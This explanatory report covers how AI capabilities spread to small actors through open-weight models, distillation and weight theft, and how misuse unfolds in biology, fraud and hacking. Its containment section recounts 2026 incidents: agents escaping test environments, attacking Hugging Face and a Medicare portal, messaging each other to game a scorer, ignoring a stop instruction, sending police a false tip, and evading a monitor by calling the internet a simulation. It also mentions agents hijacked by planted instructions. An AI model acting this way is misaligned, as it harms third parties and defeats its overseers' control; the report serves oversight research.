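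In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on one consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. It compared scores on two sets of exam-style questions, an earlier version of the Intelligence Index, and a site where users vote for the better of two answers. The largest open-weight models are far too big for such hardware, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's three-month lag is a poor guide to what a hobbyist can run at home. General scores can also understate how useful a small model is, since someone may fine-tune it to do one job well.

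Access through open-weight models depends on companies being willing to give away models that are expensive to develop. The analyst firm RedMonk found that companies are waiting longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, and that the reasons have shifted from safety reviews to business, as reported in Japanese in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Meta has moved from open-weight models to a closed one, and Moonshot and Alibaba have put tighter licences on their largest models.

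One company's release can shorten the lag even if most others show restraint. In late October 2026, the best downloadable models scored 32 on the revised Intelligence Index, 26 points behind the leader. Eight days later, Moonshot released a downloadable model that scored 46.

### Distillation

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. If the teacher's output includes its reasoning steps, the student learns to imitate those too.

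Distillation works even on a small scale. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used another OpenAI model to translate them. They then fine-tuned an open-weight model from Alibaba on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. The project is described in a Reuters investigation covering more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published by NDTV as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. The investigation notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. Distillation is better at transferring chosen skills to a smaller model that costs less to run.

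In September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. According to their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from these models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they say it is the "critical core" of these companies' work. They also call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of the data.

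The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. They also sent requests through "transfer stations", unofficial resellers that hide customers' locations to get around the American companies' regional restrictions. If one route was blocked, their software switched to another.

Providers can look for accounts that run day and night, or new subscriptions that reach their usage limit at once. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the agencies' recommended responses, which include checking identities more strictly, showing less of a model's reasoning, and quietly switching suspicious customers to a weaker model. These measures suit large campaigns, but someone who wanted 5,000 answers could collect them in a month by asking about 170 questions a day, which would look much like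 ordinary heavy use.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique used by companies worldwide and said some American firms had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. The spokesperson accused the United States of double standards and of seeking a monopoly over computing power, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* also quotes the ministry as calling the regional restrictions unfair terms.

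The two governments had already discussed the matter privately in July. According to an American official cited by NDTV, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments. Distillation is not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models.

Sources disagree about how much of Chinese models' progress distillation explains. The same American official said Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. DeepSeek's published techniques support the second account, because they reduced the compute needed for training regardless of what data the company used.

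The best evidence for settling the dispute would come from comparing two otherwise identical models, one trained with the American answers and one without. Counting extracted tokens can't settle it. Billions of tokens are few compared with the trillions that developers use for pre-training, but a well-chosen example of reasoning can teach a model much more than an ordinary web page.

The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3. Both came out in the second half of 2025, months after the original R1, so they could have contributed only to later versions. The claim that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 is possible, but Moonshot would have had to work very quickly, since the two models appeared only weeks apart in the summer of 2026.

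How much Chinese progress depends on distillation matters for small actors because they rely on the models that Chinese companies release. Blocking distillation would lengthen the diffusion lag for everyone who uses Chinese open-weight models if it is the main cause of that progress, but would make little difference if engineering matters more. Distilled models could help criminals even if Chinese companies never overtake American ones, because a criminal only needs a model good enough for the crime. "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in remarks quoted in AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

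### Theft of weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model, while distillation yields only a partial imitation. The thief needs a way into the developer's systems, such as a stolen password, a software flaw or help from an employee. As of December 2025, there was no publicly confirmed case of such a theft.

The size of the file helps defenders somewhat. A file as big as Kimi K3's would take about three and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the developer limited outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to one megabit per second, copying would take about 144 days, leaving much more time to notice it. The limit wouldn't stop an insider who can walk out with a storage drive.

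A small actor that stole a frontier model might not have enough chips to run it. The greater danger for non-proliferation is that a capable thief, such as a foreign intelligence service, steals the weights and sells or leaks them. The result would be like an open-weight release, except that the developer would have had no chance to prepare the model for one.

### When does a lead protect people?

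Small actors gain from all these channels, but large developers keep advancing too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper and more efficient compute. The access effect lets more actors afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets each actor reach a higher level on the same budget. Large developers therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, and small actors reach them later.

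Suppose a large developer spends $1 billion on training and a small team spends $1 million. If efficiency improves sixfold in a year, each can do what would previously have taken six times its budget, so the large developer keeps its thousandfold advantage. At that rate, the small team would need almost four years to reach the large developer's present level, since that is how long efficiency would take to improve a thousandfold. An open-weight release can shorten that to a few months.

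A lead in AI capability protects people when the outcome depends on who has the better model. If defenders use a stronger model to find and fix software flaws before attackers find them, an attacker with last year's model has less to exploit. This works only if defenders have access to the stronger model and use it in time. It works less well if performance levels off, because small actors can then catch up with the leaders.

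The best model's lead matters much less when a capability is dangerous above some absolute level. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a better model elsewhere doesn't make the weapon less deadly. A model also doesn't have to be near the frontier to be useful to a criminal. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. That month, GLM 5.3 was 26 points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index.

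In such cases the lag can still provide warning, because frontier developers see a dangerous capability first and can tell governments and other companies to prepare before it spreads. In December 2026, the American government and eight technology companies urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind of encryption, after advances in breaking existing codes. Zvi Mowshowitz commented in *AI #197*, on thezvi, that some new AI capabilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead.

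Whether the warning is long enough depends on the defence. Three months is plenty of time to send out a browser update, but replacing the encryption in banks, government systems and old devices is likely to take years. Open-weight models could gain the same code-breaking ability before that work is finished.

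## What malicious users and independent tinkerers can do

In a simple model, the expected number of successful AI-assisted attacks is the number of people who can use a capable enough model, multiplied by the share of them who want to cause mass harm and by an attacker's chance of success. If 10 million people have access, one in a million wants mass harm, and an attempt succeeds 1% of the time, there are ten attackers and 0.1 expected successes. If better AI raises the chance of success to 10%, the expected number rises to one.

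The expected number of successes differs from the probability that at least one attacker succeeds. If the ten attackers each try once and independently, that probability is about 10% when each has a 1% chance of success (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and 65% when each has a 10% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

The three factors also affect one another. A wider release may mostly add people with little skill, which increases the number with access but lowers their average chance of success. People with the skill to succeed may have more to lose by trying. The last factor should be the success rate among people who would actually attack, which a test on volunteers can only approximate.

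### Access and motive

People who aren't registered customers can also gain access to a hosted model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a criminal market in stolen customer accounts and access keys. One reseller used an account as a relay to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers.

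Another reseller ran a platform for life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. When Claude refused a sensitive biology request, the platform sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. A careful provider can therefore lose a dangerous customer to a less careful one without making anyone safer.

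The second factor, the share who want mass harm, is close to what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual" in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). These are people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. Bostrom argues that human characters and circumstances vary so much that a few people would choose almost any given action, however immoral or self-defeating. Their reasons might include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity. He doesn't estimate how many such people there are, and the one in a million above is only an illustration. The second factor also includes people who would kill thousands but don't want to end civilisation, so it should be larger than the apocalyptic residual.

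How much a small share matters depends on the damage one attacker can do. Bostrom imagines a world in which five semi-skilled people could build a small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a biological agent that killed billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

Some people do want to kill on a mass scale. Bostrom notes that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons. Past attempts may understate the desire for such weapons, because people seldom attempt what they think is impossible. But most of the misuse that AI companies have reported involves money, politics or the interests of a state. The five biology cases in Anthropic's report involve working scientists, and the company does not claim that the scientists intended harm. These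 reports can't show how many would-be mass killers exist, because careful attackers hide the purpose of their requests and developers receive no data from people who run downloaded models.

With so little data, overall estimates depend on judgement. The experts Saeri and colleagues consulted estimated a more than 10% chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks within five years, even if society took practical precautions. Here too, the catastrophe could be purely financial.

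### Can AI turn a novice into a biologist?

Uplift is how much AI raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other tools. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems. This was a reason to expect a lot of uplift in biology, although answering questions is different from working in a laboratory.

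*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the laboratory part directly. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers gave them only the goals, so participants had to work out the methods and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

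The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so, and five without it.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Central tasks: researchers' assumption beforehand | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Central tasks: outside forecasters' prediction | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Central tasks: actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells: all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
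| Growing cells: participants who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI helped most with growing cells, where the group with AI succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was statistically significant only among people who attended nearly all the sessions. Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI seems to have helped people start and get further, even when they didn't finish.

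The transcripts suggest why AI did not help more. Models gave good step-by-step instructions for routine work, but they often supplied wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices had little basis for spotting the errors. People who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, perhaps because videos show what careful handling looks like.

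So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. After seeing the data, they combined the results from all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made people 1.32 times as likely to complete the central tasks, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. In the example at the start of this section, that would raise the expected number of successful attacks from 0.1 to about 0.13, or to 0.24 at the top of the range.

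That calculation treats success in the trial as success in an attack, which is much harder. Participants did not have to obtain restricted materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, and the trial did not test whether anyone could make or spread a weapon. In other ways the trial was harder than real life, because participants couldn't consult other people, study at home or continue after eight weeks. Their models had the safety filters switched off, so refusals are unlikely to explain the weak result.

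Models have improved since the trial, in which participants had o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 for most of the time and GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that, in tests done entirely on computers, novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet, and even experts. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its 2025 models had clearly been unable to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biology, but that it could no longer say this of its current models. This means that tests can no longer rule out such help for skilled users. It doesn't show that a novice with a 2026 model would succeed in a laboratory.

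Some of this knowledge is also available from open-weight models, without a provider's filters. Zhang, whose work the first section discussed, reports that OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. It scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about practical biological know-how and troubleshooting.

A large gain in laboratory skill might not raise the danger in proportion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what it would mean if a future version of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. They associated that result with twice the chance of a human-caused outbreak. This makes sense if skill is only one of several obstacles, or if many such outbreaks would come from accidents at established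 laboratories.

The cases Anthropic found also suggest that experts may get more from AI than novices do. One researcher with institutional backing exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters restricted the work to its weakest models, which the company judged gave mainly clerical help. A customer of the reseller's relay used the stronger Claude Opus 5 and took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on viruses related to smallpox. The filters allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus, though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

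### What Aum Shinrikyo lacked

Aum Shinrikyo shows what a group with the motive, money and trained scientists could and couldn't do without AI. In the early 1990s it tried to make biological weapons and released what it had produced in and around Tokyo, but no one is known to have died from these releases. Its anthrax was a harmless strain. It had more success with chemical weapons. In March 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands.

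In a 2011 study that drew on interviews with former members of the cult, Richard Danzig and colleagues stressed the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing a task and can't easily learn from written instructions. The cult's chemists had more of it than the people running its biological programme. Strict loyalty also let the leaders pursue weapons for years, but secrecy limited whom they could ask for help.

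A modern AI model could make up for part of this. It can answer some questions that would otherwise require recruiting an expert, who might go to the police, and it might help a group discover that its strain was harmless. It can't yet give an inexperienced person steady hands or the ability to recognise unhealthy cells, and the 2025 trial suggests that these skills still matter. A group like Aum, with some trained members and years to practise, would probably gain more from AI than the novices in the trial did. Such a group's chance of success is the most worrying, but no trial has measured it.

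### Fraud and hacking

Computer crime has fewer of these physical obstacles, and there is much more evidence that criminals use AI for it. Most of what companies report is ordinary fraud that AI speeds up. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes a romance scam that OpenAI found targeting men in Indonesia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements, translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian workers, and estimate how much each victim might pay. They handled hundreds of targets at a time and claimed to take in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI couldn't verify that. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that in August OpenAI banned accounts belonging to another operation, in the Cambodian town of Poipet, which ran romance, investment and fake-police scams.

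OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that malicious groups usually combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several companies' models. A ban by one company may therefore interrupt only part of an operation.

The hacking cases are more serious. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who worked alone in the spring of 2026, using AI access stolen from other customers. The activist broke into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw and took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including people's political opinions. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to publish it, took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company. In another break-in, they collected more than 2,100 sets of login credentials from over 40 organisations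 in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

A third group, whose members included two Chinese undergraduates, had AI agents search security products for flaws around the clock. In a month, one of its projects produced more than a dozen possible zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced that the company had, for the first time, found an attacker with a working zero-day attack that it believed AI had helped develop. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that.

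Anthropic's evidence supports a narrower claim than its conclusion that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." The lone activist built specialised software, and one of the students had interned at a security company. These people already had some skill, and AI let them do what would once have taken a team. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic found that high-risk users stood out for orchestration, meaning how well they directed AI agents and tools, and no longer for technical skill.

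Threat reports also can't measure uplift the way a trial can, because nobody knows what the same criminals would have achieved without AI. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and says they aren't typical. It can see only what happens on its own service, and it has a commercial interest in appearing vigilant. Still, the thefts have real victims, which makes them better evidence of harm than a benchmark score.

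### Claude Mythos

None of Anthropic's hacking cases involved its most capable models, the Mythos class. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and initially gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Sceptics accused the company of exaggeration, so researchers at Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). They considered finding a software flaw separately from developing an exploit, a working way to take advantage of the flaw.

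On a scale combining about fifteen exploit benchmarks, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was indeed no better, or had used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute also found a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps.

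The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Among 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic was also offering up to $100 million of free use to the organisations searching for flaws, so the rise might reflect more searching rather than a better model. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked free software project, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw that earlier tools had missed. A security startup claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos.

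The improvement in exploits may matter more to an attacker. Software makers publish many flaws when they fix them, and an attacker who can quickly turn a published flaw into an exploit can attack anyone who hasn't updated. Epoch AI concludes that if capabilities like these became widely available, organisations would need to install fixes much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

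AI hacking capabilities were already spreading. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought such capabilities could be kept from malicious actors. Only four months later, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 developed attacks on Firefox, which supports that view.

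### Harm on ordinary hardware

Many harmful uses don't need a model nearly as capable as Mythos. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) looked at models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (mostly the weights described earlier), which are small enough to run on relatively cheap equipment. Puri collected benchmark scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to score 35% had fallen about tenfold in a year.

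Puri then estimated the computing power needed for harmful campaigns, including disinformation, fraud with cloned voices, targeted scam emails and sexual extortion with fake images. Puri based the scale of the campaigns on real events, such as the automated accounts around the Brexit referendum and a business scam that cost companies millions of dollars. Puri divided each campaign into pieces of text, images and audio, measured the computation a chip used to generate each kind, and ran repeated simulations with different assumptions about model size, image quality and message length.

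For every campaign, a single older Nvidia data-centre chip or the chip in a high-end Apple desktop computer could have supplied the computing power for much of the estimated range. Ten of the Nvidia chips, which cost thousands of dollars in total second-hand, would have exceeded even the highest estimates. Several ordinary uses of AI that Puri measured, such as predicting protein structures, needed more computing power than any of the campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop a lot of legitimate work.

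The simulation shows that an attacker could produce the material, but not that the campaign would succeed. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully shown small models to be good enough, but cites some evidence that they are. In one experiment, models with as few as seven billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a group of people. In another, listeners recognised fake audio only about 60% of the time. But a fraudster must also find victims, get past spam filters and collect the money, and a disinformation campaign needs an audience. Help Net Security reports that most of the Facebook pages in one Russia-linked campaign using ChatGPT had only a few hundred followers.

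Access to a model is no longer much of an obstacle to fraud. The formula gives many successful frauds because many people want money and each attempt is cheap, but the harm from any one attempt is limited.

### People who build their own agents

Independent tinkerers can also cause harm without intending to commit a crime. In April 2023 an anonymous developer launched ChaosGPT, an agent built with an OpenAI model and Auto-GPT, a free program that let a model set tasks for itself and carry them out. The developer gave it goals that included destroying humanity. It searched the web for information about powerful weapons and posted hostile messages on Twitter, but achieved nothing else of note. Whether the developer was serious made little difference, because the model wasn't capable enough to carry out its goals.

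By 2026 an agent could cause trouble without any such instruction. That February, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the free charting software Matplotlib, rejected a code change from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then looked into his background and published a blog post attacking him. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run personal AI agents on their own computers. Its anonymous operator later called the project a social experiment and denied having ordered the attack. If that account is true, the harm came from the operator's carelessness in letting an agent publish under its own name with very little supervision.

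A careless owner can also make it easier for someone else to do harm. Anthropic lists OpenClaw agents among the targets of criminals, who hide instructions in material the agent reads to make it act on their behalf. The owner may have only connected the agent to an email account.

Some independent builders do intend harm. Anthropic also found a small team of Russian freelancers, apparently not working for a state agency, who used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. The software could choose targets, including people, and order a detonation without human approval. The team tested it in simulations and loaded parts of it onto circuit boards. The team had used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work, so most of what Anthropic could see looked harmless.

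These cases show how such harm can arise, but not how often it does. A hostile blog post gets attention, but the news rarely covers agents that sort someone's email without incident or the many that delete a file or waste money.

### Building a dangerous system or adapting one

Training a general-purpose model near the frontier from scratch is still far too expensive for individuals and small groups, even with the falling costs described earlier, but they can train narrow models. The Russian freelancers trained their own image-recognition model on a rented chip, and some of the models that produced the fake audio in Puri's evidence had fewer than ten million parameters, small enough for a hobbyist to train.

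Turning a model into an agent takes software that gives it goals, tools, a memory and permission to act, and one person can write that software. In November 2025, Anthropic described how a suspected state-sponsored group had organised AI agents to carry out attacks with little human involvement. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same approach among every class of attacker it investigated, and free software reproduced much of that approach. The diffusion lag in this case was less than a year, and nobody had to train a model.

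A small actor can therefore build a new and dangerous agent, but for now the agent's general abilities come from a model that a larger organisation trained. If an individual, or more probably a large developer, discovered and published a much cheaper way to train such a model, small actors would no longer depend on others to release one.

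## Why containment is continuing work

Small actors still depend on models that large developers train. In 2026, several of those developers discovered that they had failed to contain their own models. AI agents left test environments or entered other organisations' computers without permission, and some developers took months to notice. No developer can rule this out by certifying a model once, because the model, its tools and its surroundings keep changing afterwards.

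Behaviour can change during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the training process rewards success. If a task has a loophole, the process can also reward cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly tried to probe the limits of their environment and sent each other unauthorised messages.

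Running more agents exposes failures that a small test misses. Suppose an agent breaks its limits in one run out of 10,000, and that runs are independent. A test of 1,000 runs would miss the problem about 90% of the time, but across 50,000 runs the chance of at least one failure is more than 99%. Agents that can communicate may also do things that none of them could do alone.

Tests lose value as models improve. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that an environment realistic enough for one generation may look obviously artificial to the next, and a model may behave differently once it detects a test. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report acknowledges the same problem. The difference doesn't always make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about how a test worked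 respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

Safeguards can fail on a new model too. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a closed environment that the company had tested, by combining previously unknown flaws. When Anthropic ran a new monitor over the record of one of its incidents, the monitor missed the danger because the model kept describing the real internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

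### Tasks that recur with every model

Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that by November 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were investing in tests they could run throughout development. The table draws mainly on OpenAI's accounts and on Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| Stage | Recurring tasks | Who does them |
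|---|---|---|
| Before and during training | Check that tasks are solvable and don't reward cheating; watch for new behaviour; go back to an earlier version if necessary | The staff who build the tasks, and a separate review team |
| Before internal use | Check the test environment's isolation before every test; have the model try to escape under supervision; state what is off limits; monitor runs live | Security and testing teams; outside testers who use their own environments |
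| At release | Repeat tests for known failures; search for new ones; test the finished product with its tools and filters | Safety teams and outside evaluators, with managers who can refuse the release |
| After release | Monitor real use; retest after updates or new tools; investigate and report incidents; turn each new failure into a test | Monitoring and response teams; customers who connect the model to their own systems |

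Even the wording of an instruction matters. Anthropic asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", which becomes false if somebody sets up the environment badly.

This work takes a lot of staff. In spring 2026, before it knew of any incidents, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It had also been producing training tasks faster than it could check them, so in April it froze changes for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of the tasks. Some faulty tasks still got through because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings. A startup would have enough staff for only part of this work, and someone running a downloaded model at home usually has no monitoring and nobody to respond to an alert.

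### The 2026 incidents

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 23 September |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | From 10 July, with warning signs in May | 19 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April | July | 30 July |
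| An early Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January | August | 9 September |
| Claude sends police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October |

During an internal test, an OpenAI agent researching health spending worked around access controls on Australia's Medicare portal, which publishes statistics on the country's public health insurance. The agent read non-public files and wrote others to an internal server, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*, but neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that it had reached patient records.

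OpenAI discovered the intrusion in a review prompted partly by the Hugging Face attack. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* reports that OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, by emailing a public mailbox. The government's own systems had also failed to detect the agent, and the prime minister ordered an investigation into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

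The July attack grew out of a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and it intended the agents to work separately and offline. Some tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet and looked for ways to cheat.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already worked out how to generate the test's answers. Their reasoning shows that they attacked mainly to find clues about the automatic scorer. They wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answers.

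The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took some private data and login credentials. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, though OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. An OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who handled a related outage in early July did not know how serious this was. They rebuilt the affected system and restarted the tests, and agents soon re-established contact.

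Afterwards OpenAI paused some training and kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. It now requires automated monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

METR's investigation was limited. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they examined and could redact non-public information. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The team relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read the enormous records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists what the agreement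 left out, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It scanned about 141,000 transcripts of what models wrote and did, and found three incidents. The search had missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident turned up in August. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

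All four incidents happened in environments that the same outside partner had built and mistakenly left connected to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records. Two of the three organisations in the July report hadn't noticed (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*). Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests until it had added live monitoring that can block an escape attempt, and it set rules for outside testers.

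Other developers had similar failures. The Russian outlet The Insider reported in *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare* that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during tests in May, and that Google was at least the fourth large developer to admit such an intrusion in 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

Anthropic's October report covered less serious behaviour in ordinary web tasks. Claude got around website restrictions and submitted a form after being told to stop before submitting it. In another run, it sent police a tip containing invented information, which they treated as spam. The tip was discovered 72 days after it was sent, according to the dates in Southern (2026), *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude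 bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic considered the harm minimal but restricted live internet access in all its internal tests until it could show that its safeguards were reliable.

More cases may follow. In September, sources told Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behaviour (Anews, *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents*, 2026). Most had caused no known harm, and some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

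### A release that testing stopped

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model was less likely to give up on hard tasks, but it fell short on staying within its authorised task and telling users what it had done. It also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, so the earlier model's test results would have been a poor guide to its behaviour. The system cards for OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 models, which describe how the company tested them, cover both kinds of failure.

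OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company will sometimes give up a planned release because of a safety test. But OpenAI set the standard and judged the results itself, so outsiders can't tell how strict the standard was. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. A release check would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible.

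### Negligence or misalignment?

One view is that these incidents show ordinary engineering negligence. Anthropic's partner left a connection open, and OpenAI ran hacking tests without its usual monitors and then mishandled a warning. Chan quotes an expert who says nobody should be surprised when an AI system that can choose its own methods meets a goal in unintended ways.

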